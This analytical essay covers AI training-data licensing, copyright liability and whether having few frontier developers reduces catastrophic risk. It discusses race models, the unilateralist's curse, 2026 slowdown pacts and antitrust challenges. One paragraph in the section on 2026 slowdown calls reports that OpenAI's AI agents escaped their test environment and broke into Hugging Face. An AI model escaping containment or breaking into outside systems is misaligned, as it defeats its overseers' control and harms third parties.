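
Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. Really Simple Licensing, launched in September 2025, builds on this by letting publishers state their prices and conditions in a form that software can read. Publishers that have joined include BuzzFeed, Vox Media and USA Today Co. A start-up's crawler could in principle read the terms of a million sites without negotiating with any of them, which would remove much of the transaction cost that Carrier and Slater described.

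Crawlers can ignore publishers' voluntary restrictions. The Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* reports that 12.9% of AI bots bypassed them, up from 3.3% six months earlier. A developer that pays for pages therefore competes with others that take the same pages for free.

Cloudflare, which handles about 20% of the world's internet traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in mid-2025 and started a pilot in which publishers charge for each page a crawler fetches. TollBit, a start-up, offers a similar service and takes no commission from publishers. The Open Markets Institute's *Joint White Paper Plots Sustainable Path for AI, Cloudflare, and the Future* warns that a few such infrastructure companies could come to control access to journalism.

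Charging per page suits retrieval much better than training. An answer might need five pages, which would cost five cents at one cent each. Training a general-purpose model takes billions of pages. Fetching 50 billion would cost $50 million at a tenth of a cent each and $500 million at one cent. Established developers collected most of their pages before anyone charged, so a high price per page would fall mainly on newcomers.

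### What small developers buy, and what they pay

Small developers also buy licences. In the list by Jia and colleagues, start-ups made 15 of the 57 deals that name a buyer, or about a quarter. Runway licensed images from Getty for its video generator, and the medical search company OpenEvidence licensed journals from the publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine. Most of these start-ups make a specialised product. Mistral is the only one that competes mainly in general-purpose language models, and the dashboard classifies its deal with the news agency Agence France-Presse as a retrieval deal.

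*Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* describes a seller that serves companies of every size. The foundation sells fast, reliable access to Wikipedia, whose text anyone may reuse for free under its open licence. Its customers include the companies in that title, Google, and Pleias, a small developer of language models. Pleias could get the same articles for free, so it is paying for convenience, and the market for this service does not depend on copyright lawsuits.

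*The Economics of AI Training Data* gives some prices per item, which show how much the cost of a collection depends on the material.

| Material and seller | Price | Cost of a collection |
|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction books, HarperCollins | $5,000 per book for three years | 40,000 books: $200 million |
| Photographs and illustrations, Freepik | 2 to 4 cents per image | 200 million images: $4–8 million |
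| Songs, independent labels | €0.30 to €2 per track | 1 million tracks: €0.3–2 million |
| Unpublished video, individual creators | $1 to $4 per minute | 10,000 hours: $0.6–2.4 million |

A start-up with $100 million could license enough images, songs or video to train a specialised generator. In 2025 the audio start-ups ElevenLabs and Music.AI gained access to millions of songs already cleared for AI training, in a deal reportedly worth $10 million over several years.

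Books are far more expensive to license. At HarperCollins's price, the 482,460 books in Anthropic's settlement would cost $2.4 billion, more than the $1.5 billion Anthropic paid, and the licences would expire after three years. HarperCollins was licensing selected titles, so a bulk buyer would presumably get a discount. Still, a start-up that relies on the *Bartz* ruling could buy 40,000 second-hand books for $400,000 instead of licensing them for $200 million. It would license them only if it expected to lose in court or wanted something more than the text.

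None of the trackers lists a small developer that has licensed enough text to train a general-purpose model from scratch. So far, the marketplaces have helped small companies that need news to answer users' questions or a limited collection for a particular product.

### Legal advantage or purchasing power

Large developers might sign most of the deals because liability favours them, since they can afford licences that smaller rivals cannot. They might also do so because they buy most of everything the industry uses. Anthropic, for example, has committed to buy $200 billion of chips and cloud services from Google over five years and $100 billion of cloud services from Amazon over ten, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter May 2026* (2026). That averages $50 billion a year while both contracts run. Media and the Machine's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals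 I'm Tracking* estimated the whole market for AI content licences at $816 million a year, about a sixtieth of Anthropic's yearly average.

Companies that spend this much would probably sign most of the content deals even if copyright law gave them no advantage. Several of the deals also cover things that copyright law does not require them to buy, such as fast access to Wikipedia or to Reddit posts that Reddit does not own.

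Among the large companies, though, those with more money do not always sign more licences. Google is much richer than OpenAI but has signed far fewer public deals, perhaps because publishers already let its crawler access their sites. Anthropic has spent tens of billions on compute but had no announced licence as of June 2026. OpenAI's many deals seem to reflect its strategy at least as much as its size.

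Lawsuits affect the market too, because some developers evidently pay for licences to avoid legal claims. News Corp, CNN, Reddit, USA Today Co. and the New York Times each license material to at least one AI company while suing another. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the case ended with a licence in May 2026.

Even so, liability may not give large developers an advantage. Jing argues that owners sue the companies that can pay. She cites research on firms that buy patents in order to sue over them, which found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's cash roughly doubled its odds of being sued. If copyright owners behave the same way, large developers sign most of the licences because they face most of the legal threats, and small rivals save money by going unnoticed. Lemley and Noti-Victor would also expect large developers to sign most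 of the licences, but for the opposite reason, so we can't tell which explanation is right from who signs.

Purchasing power and the demand for fresh news probably explain most of the pattern, with lawsuits deciding some individual deals. Comparing what a publisher charges a start-up and a large developer for the same archive would better test whether licences hold small companies back. Sellers such as Shutterstock and the Wikimedia Foundation sell to both, but have not published what each customer pays.

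## Whether a developer can reach the frontier without buying licences

If newcomers can get good training data without buying licences or risking a lawsuit, the difficulty of licensing enough text matters less, and legal exposure should not reduce the number of frontier developers. Some developers have tried openly licensed text, others have bought and scanned books or used text generated by other models, and some work in countries whose laws allow more copying.

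### Openly licensed text

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains about 8 terabytes of text that anyone may use, change and share for any purpose. The text comes from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, research papers, Wikipedia, computer code and books published before 1929. Kandpal and colleagues left out works whose licences forbid commercial use. They also dropped several sources because of what they call licence laundering, where somebody who does not own a work republishes it under an open licence.

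They then trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model beat older models of the same size and amount of training, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did well on code and academic knowledge but worse on everyday reasoning, perhaps because the collection has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports. On most tests both models trailed Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which is similar in size but was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

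Openly licensed text is too scarce for training at frontier scale. To reach 2 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues repeated some sources up to 16 times. Training on 36 trillion tokens with the same mixture would mean repeating them up to almost 300 times, with diminishing returns. The shortage is worse in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts typical training sets at 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens.

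The quality of openly licensed text is also a problem. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The Common Pile beat the three other openly licensed collections on every test, but FineWeb, a collection of ordinary web pages, did best on most of them.

The successors released in 2026 are mostly smaller. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, which has 1.8 billion parameters and is weaker than the Comma models. *Mimir* (2026) describes a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The Dutch model GPT-NL combines openly licensed text with material licensed specifically for it, according to *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), so its developers did not avoid licences altogether.

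### Apertus and the web without opt-outs

The Swiss model Apertus is much larger. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them in languages other than English.

Most of Apertus's training text is not openly licensed. Its developers used ordinary web pages unless a site's robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, and they applied each block to copies of the site going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. If they could not find a robots.txt file, they treated the site as usable. The developers paid no licence fees, but they would still be exposed to liability in a country that required permission for training.

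The rule for owners who say nothing can matter far more than the rule for owners who object. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) considered MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images, for the next version of Apertus. Excluding the sites that had opted out removed about 2% of the collection, while accepting only sites in their robots.txt database would have removed 96%.

The team also tried to stop Apertus from memorising text by leaving a random selection of tokens out of those the model had to predict during training. This makes it hard for the model to learn a long passage word for word. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the method worked even for passages the model had seen 128 times. It should reduce claims over copied output, like the one OpenAI lost in Munich, but the developer still copies the text to train the model.

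The table compares the 70-billion-parameter versions with two smaller models. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is another model with published training data, and Gemma is Google's open-weight family. All scores are percentages from Xu and colleagues, with the models' extended reasoning switched off.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | OLMo 3.1 (32 billion) | Gemma 4 (31 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
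| MMLU-Pro, academic knowledge | 44.7 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 84.8 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 72.1 |
| HumanEval, programming | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| Global-MMLU, knowledge in many languages | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 84.7 |

Each GPQA question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version of Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

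The opt-outs probably explain little of this gap. In a related experiment on models of 1.5 billion parameters, Fan and colleagues found that respecting opt-outs hardly affected general knowledge, though excluding the major publishers hurt performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. Apertus was also trained with less computing power than commercial models. Xu and colleagues gave the larger version of Apertus 1.5 only half of its planned additional training because they needed the machines for their next project. OLMo does better on most of these tests with fewer than half the parameters, which suggests that training methods matter as well.

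Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Ibrahim that full openness rules out some data and that this affects performance. But one of Apertus's leaders said the project was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies", according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). Nobody has yet trained a model on web data that excludes opted-out sites, spent as much on it as a frontier developer would, and published the results.

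### Buying and scanning books

In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup held that Anthropic could lawfully buy books in bulk, cut off the bindings, scan the pages and throw the paper away. He allowed this partly because each scan replaced a copy that Anthropic had paid for, and Anthropic did not pass the scans on. Developers that shared one set of scans could not rely on that reasoning, so each newcomer would have to repeat work that cost Anthropic tens of millions of dollars. Copyhype notes that Anthropic treated even the collection's existence as a trade secret.

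A start-up could still afford a useful collection of books. If a second-hand book costs $15 including scanning, a million books cost $15 million. A book of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, so the collection would hold 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 15 trillion Apertus was trained on. Matching that total would take about 115 million books, almost three times as many as Google has scanned. Books can add long, well-edited text to a training set, but the start-up would need the web for most of its data.

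This method works only while courts treat training as fair use, and Anthropic's settlement means that no higher court will review Alsup's decision in that case. Anthropic reached the frontier after scanning books, but it also trained on unlicensed web text.

### Text written by other models

Abbott and Marar expect synthetic data, which is generated by software, to relieve shortages. A developer can have one model write exercises for another, or train a new model to imitate a stronger one (distillation). *MixtureVitae* (2025) adds synthetic instructions and reasoning examples to mostly openly licensed text, because good ones are scarce. Mimir's developers turned Common Pile documents into exercises such as continuing a passage or filling in missing words. Three sets of these exercises make up about 4% of Mimir's training data.

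Kandpal and colleagues excluded all text generated by language models from the Common Pile. They thought it unsettled whether anyone can openly license text from a model trained on unlicensed works. If the text repeats a protected passage, a developer that trains on it also copies that passage.

The other obstacle is contractual. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. A developer that breaks this rule can lose its account or face a claim for breach of contract. It is less likely to owe statutory damages to the model's owner, since US copyright requires a human author and most model output has none. For a small company, losing access to the model may be the more serious threat.

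*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes how a small developer dealt with these restrictions when building a Tamil-language model. The developer allowed Claude, GPT and Gemini to plan the work, write code and invent users' questions, but only open-weight models to write the replies on which Agaram trained. An audit of one version still found 37 lines rewritten with Claude, including some replies, and the developer kept all 37 out of the released model's data. The developer also found a Tamil dataset with an open licence, although the English original allowed only non-commercial use. Dealing with AI companies instead of human authors still involved transaction costs. The developer had used software from two providers to extract text from scanned pages and asked both for permission to train on the results, but neither had granted it by October 26, 2026.

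Open-weight models offer a lawful alternative when their licences allow distillation. DeepSeek's R1, for example, has such a licence, and Mimir's data include a public collection of reasoning examples generated by R1. But the three companies with the strongest public models prohibit distilling them, so a newcomer that obeys their terms has to learn from models that are some months behind. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025 of distilling its models without permission. It is hard to prove that a company has broken such terms, or to enforce them against a company in another country.

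Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, can take the model beyond its teacher. If software can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming, the model does not need human solutions to copy. Xu and colleagues used this method on Apertus 1.5, and the larger version's score for following instructions rose by 7.3 points. The model had already learned language from trillions of tokens of web text, so although reinforcement learning can replace some expensive human examples, a new developer would still need such text first.

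### Training in another country

Some countries have copyright exceptions that allow the copying needed for text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large collections of works.

| Place | Can a company train without permission? | Can owners opt out? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, 2019 directive | Yes | Yes | The company must have lawful access to the works |
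| Japan, since 2019 | Yes | No general right | The use must not be for enjoying the work or unreasonably harm the owner |
| Singapore, since 2021 | Yes | No, and contracts cannot remove the exception | The company must have lawful access to the works |
| China | No specific exception | – | Developers must respect intellectual property |

EU copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining. Universities, other research organisations and cultural institutions may mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects. Everyone else may mine works unless the owner has opted out, which must be done in machine-readable form for material online. Apertus's developers removed 8% of their English text because of opt-outs, which gives a rough idea of how much a developer loses, although the figure covers only robots.txt files and more sites may opt out later. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the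 Munich court held that the second exception did not cover song lyrics that the model had memorised.

An American company might avoid some copyright claims by training its models in Japan or Singapore. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Getty dropped its British claim over training when it could not prove that the training had taken place in Britain. But copyright owners can still sue over output in the countries where the company has customers. The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, and according to its preamble, this applies wherever they trained the model. A small developer would gain little from moving its training abroad if it then had to stay out of its largest markets.

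Chinese developers have no clear legal permission to train on copyrighted works, but Chinese courts have ordered them to pay much smaller damages. In 2024 a court in Guangzhou ordered the operator of an AI service that generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. Chinese developers can also reach American users by publishing their models' weights, without holding assets in the United States that a court could seize. US export controls on advanced chips have probably held them back more than copyright has.

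There is some evidence that copyright exceptions help research. Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé compared academic publications across countries and found that data mining made up a smaller share of research where scholars needed copyright owners' consent for it. But countries with looser rules may differ in other ways, and the data predate the boom in large language models. There seems to be no similar study of whether exceptions bring in new AI developers.

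A simple comparison of countries gives little sign that permissive copyright rules help developers reach the frontier. Japan and Singapore have the most permissive rules in the table but no developer close to the frontier, while nearly all such developers are in the United States and China, where the law is less clear. This fits the view that compute, talent and money matter more than copyright. It is weak evidence, though, because a Japanese developer that wants American customers still has to worry about American lawsuits.

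### Developers before and after the lawsuits

Authors began suing OpenAI and Meta over books used in training at the end of June 2023. If the threat of liability had quickly concentrated the market, fewer developers should be near the frontier now than were then. The table counts developers of general-purpose language models. "Near" means very roughly one generation behind the best model.

| Developer | June 2023 | December 2026 |
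|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At the frontier | At the frontier |
| Anthropic | Near | At the frontier |
| Google | Near | At the frontier |
| Meta | Near | Near |
| Inflection | Near | Left the race in 2024 |
| Aleph Alpha | Near | Left the race in 2024 |
| Cohere | Near | Further behind |
| AI21 Labs | Near | Further behind |
| xAI | No model yet | Near, now part of SpaceX |
| Mistral | No model yet | Near, open-weight |
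| DeepSeek | No model yet | Near, open-weight |
| Moonshot AI | No model yet | Near, open-weight |
| Alibaba | Early models, well behind | Near, mainly open-weight |
| Amazon | Early models, well behind | Near, open-weight |
| **At or near the frontier** | **8** | **10** |

Four developers dropped out of the group and six joined it. The number at the frontier rose from one to three. Which developers to count is a matter of judgement, especially for the newest open-weight models. The Next Web reported the French company Mistral's latest release in October (*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Amazon's Ergo followed on December 1. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed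 85%. Without Mistral and Amazon, the count would be eight in both years. Adding Nvidia, Microsoft and several more Chinese companies would raise the later figure.

Abbott and Marar report that seventeen laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4 by November 2024. GPT-4 was then twenty months old, and OpenAI had released better models. The figure shows that many developers could catch up with an old model while the lawsuits were pending, but it is little evidence of how many could keep up with the newest.

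Copyright does not seem to be why the companies that left did so. Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024 and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Aleph Alpha's chief executive said later that year that having a European language model was not enough of a business to justify the investment. Investors were also still willing to back American newcomers such as Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI staff, which raised $2 billion in 2025 before releasing a product.

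The six that joined are less encouraging for an ordinary American start-up. Three are Chinese, Amazon was already one of the world's largest companies, and xAI had Elon Musk behind it. One would expect this pattern if liability kept out American companies without a rich backer. Mistral is a partial exception. It began as a start-up in a country that enforces copyright, but it has not reached the frontier.

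Rising compute costs could have produced the same pattern. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models was growing 2.4-fold a year. If that rate held, the cost rose about twentyfold between June 2023 and late 2026. In the entry model, the number of firms depends on market size divided by fixed cost. If all fixed costs had risen twentyfold, the market would have had to grow twentyfold to keep the same number of firms. Demand for AI also grew enormously, and that growth could easily hide a modest effect of liability in either direction.

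The lawsuits had also not yet forced most developers to pay. Nearly all the companies in the table trained on web text without buying licences for most of it, and the first very large settlement came only in September 2025. The count is evidence that developers kept entering despite the threat of liability, but not of how many would have entered if each had needed permission before training.

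## The case that fewer frontier developers would be safer

People who argue for having few frontier developers worry mainly about catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control or helping somebody build a biological weapon. They argue that competition pushes developers to skip precautions, and that each additional developer is another that could make a disastrous mistake. This argument applies whether copyright, the price of chips or regulation keeps the number small.

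### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

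A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. When µ is small, a weak team can overtake a stronger one by cutting precautions, but when µ is large, cutting them gains very little.

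Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more than letting an equally careful rival win, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost, which gives

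*s* = µ/(*en*)

or complete safety if µ is at least *en*. If µ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 80% with five and 90% with ten.

Enmity and the number of teams have the same effect in this formula, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as safe as two teams with an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. A merger reduces both enmity and the number of teams.

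The results change when teams know more. The table applies the paper's formulas to an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 44% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

In one case, five teams are slightly safer than two. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks that strong teams don't need to take. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as more teams join. At this level of enmity, five teams are safer than two once µ exceeds about 3.8.

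Frontier developers probably fall between the last two rows. They can test each other's public models, but the leading companies also have stronger unreleased ones. Nobody has measured µ or *e* for AI, so the model supports the claim that more teams usually means more risk, but not any particular percentage. The model also implies that the openness about progress some people want from developers can add risk. With two teams and µ at 4, the risk rises from 4.7% to 12% when each team learns how capable the other is.

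### Why two developers can race as hard as ten

When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and *e* is the enmity between teams. The other teams don't affect this choice. If two teams are 0.1 apart and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If ten teams compete with the same enmity but the leader is 0.4 ahead, its safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%.

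Having more teams is more dangerous on average because the top two are likely to be closer together. The average lead is µ/(*n* + 1), so with µ at 1 it is 0.33 for two teams and 0.09 for ten. But having only a few developers does not guarantee safety. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes the present industry as a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money, and calls this a recipe for the worst outcomes.

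Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together at the frontier, so on this model losing a developer well behind them would hardly affect safety. Losing one of the three could matter much more, though the remaining two might still be close together.

A long lead gives a developer time to be careful. A company nine months ahead can spend six months on testing and still release first, whereas a company two weeks ahead cannot. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even a year or two of extra time before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But the leader has to choose to use its lead for safety, and the lead may not last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that a leading company has more power to pull others toward good safety practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

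A later model focuses on how long developers need to reach dominance rather than how many are competing. In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues (2020) found that when dominance can be reached soon, developers who ignore safety win, which harms society. When dominance takes longer to reach, some risk-taking can benefit society. These findings held for races between two developers and among several.

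### The unilateralist's curse

There are reasons besides competition to worry about having many developers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take an action that affects the others. Each person judges whether the action would do more good than harm. If everyone acts on their own judgment, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, so the action happens more often than it should. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

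Suppose n developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that its model is safe. Even if none of them is reckless or greedy, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% with three developers, 19% with four and 46% with twelve.

However, the risk in this calculation depends on the number of decisions, and each developer makes more than one. Four developers that face three decisions each run the same 46% risk as twelve that face one each. If the remaining developers in a concentrated market release models more often, some or all of the benefit disappears. The calculation also assumes that developers make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they may all make the same mistake, and having fewer developers would then reduce the risk very little.

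Developers can also adjust for the unilateralist's curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the curse is not a flaw in all collective action, because people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. To keep the total risk at 5%, each of four developers would have to reduce its own chance of error to 1.3%, and each of twelve to 0.43%. That is possible in principle, but a company that earns money from each release has a reason to be less cautious.

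Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede history does not clearly support the principle. People who acted without society's approval have sometimes done a great deal of good. This objection is weaker for actions that nobody can undo, such as releasing an open-weight model, which the developer can't recall once people have copied the files.

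### Agreements, inspections and security

A few developers should find it easier to agree on precautions than many would. If an agreement needs everyone's signature and each developer has an independent 90% chance of signing, three developers will reach it 73% of the time and ten only 35% of the time. They also have to trust each other to keep the agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that AI leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better individually by not cooperating. With three developers, each can watch the other two closely and speed up again if one of them cheats, whereas a small violation is easier to miss among twelve.

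Inspection is similarly limited by a shortage of qualified people. Amodei wants each frontier developer to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Banks in some countries already have government supervisors working alongside their staff. If only 60 people in the world could inspect frontier developers well, three developers would get 20 inspectors each, while ten would get six each.

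If several companies have a dangerous model, thieves can target the one with the weakest security. Good security is also largely a fixed cost, so large developers can afford more of it. But fewer companies can still have more sites to protect. For example, three companies with ten data centres each have 30 sites in total, while ten companies with two each have 20.

These practical arguments are easier to defend than the exact numbers in the race model, because they require no assumptions about how much rivals dislike each other. They do assume that someone takes advantage of there being fewer developers. For example, having only three companies to inspect doesn't help a government that never sends inspectors.

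### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

Events in 2026 tested whether a few developers can agree. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing down (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). That summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

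In mid-September Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators immediately, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, responded favourably within days. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

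On November 30 Amodei published his second essay, which outlined legislation requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) led with his announcement that Anthropic would delay its next large training run. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) describes their plan.

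The leaders of a few companies agreed within months that the industry should slow down, and thirty companies would probably not have agreed as quickly. They have had more trouble with the details, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet agreed on how to measure capability. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

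Most concrete steps to slow down so far have been unilateral. Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This supports the view that even a leading developer can achieve little by slowing down alone.

Having few developers was not enough to produce these proposals, either. The frontier was at least as concentrated in 2023, when an open letter asked developers to pause for six months and none of the leading ones did. Amodei now says a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models. The Hugging Face incident and faster progress seem to have changed minds more than any change in the number of companies.

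Self-interest may also explain Amodei's call for a slower race. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares when he made it. A leader benefits from any agreement that makes it harder to overtake. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, but does not argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, a small group of careful developers would only postpone the danger.

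### The White House Accord

On September 29, about two weeks after Amodei's first essay, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies promised internal safety controls, independent audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In December the White House gave them until the end of the month to hire outside auditors (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

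The Accord shows that a government can get commitments quickly when an industry has only a few leaders, but also that those commitments can be modest. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no binding rules, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed to check their own work, which has little effect on their competitive position, but did not agree to slow down, which could weaken it a great deal.

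All three developers at the frontier signed. Five of the ten developers at or near the frontier in December 2026, by the count given earlier, did not: Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Amazon keeps its main models, the Nova family, closed, though it has released the weights of Ergo. The other four all publish open-weight models. An agreement among the leaders would therefore leave out several of the developers to which the unilateralist's curse applies most strongly.

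Three of the five are Chinese. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety days after the Accord, despite progress at a summit with President Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two governments did set up a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei praised. If American developers slowed down while Chinese ones did not, their lead would shrink, and in the race model a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. Having few American developers helps much less if the race is between countries.

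### Competition law as a limit

A small group of developers can agree on safety more easily than a large one, for the same reason that a small group of sellers can more easily agree on prices. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, including price fixing. A company may slow development on its own, but it risks a lawsuit if it agrees with its rivals to do so.

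Four consumers filed that lawsuit in California on September 18 against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to Stan, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they want triple damages and a court order. They rely on the executives' own statements and have no leaked documents. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs treat both remarks as signs that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

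The plaintiffs may lose, because companies that publicly endorse a slowdown have not necessarily agreed to carry one out. The case can still discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers may tell it to stay out of any meeting about release dates.

The companies have asked for an antitrust exemption. Senators sought a narrow one in the 2026 defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Congress had enacted none by the time of the lawsuit. The Trump administration dismissed a broader request as an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call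 the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

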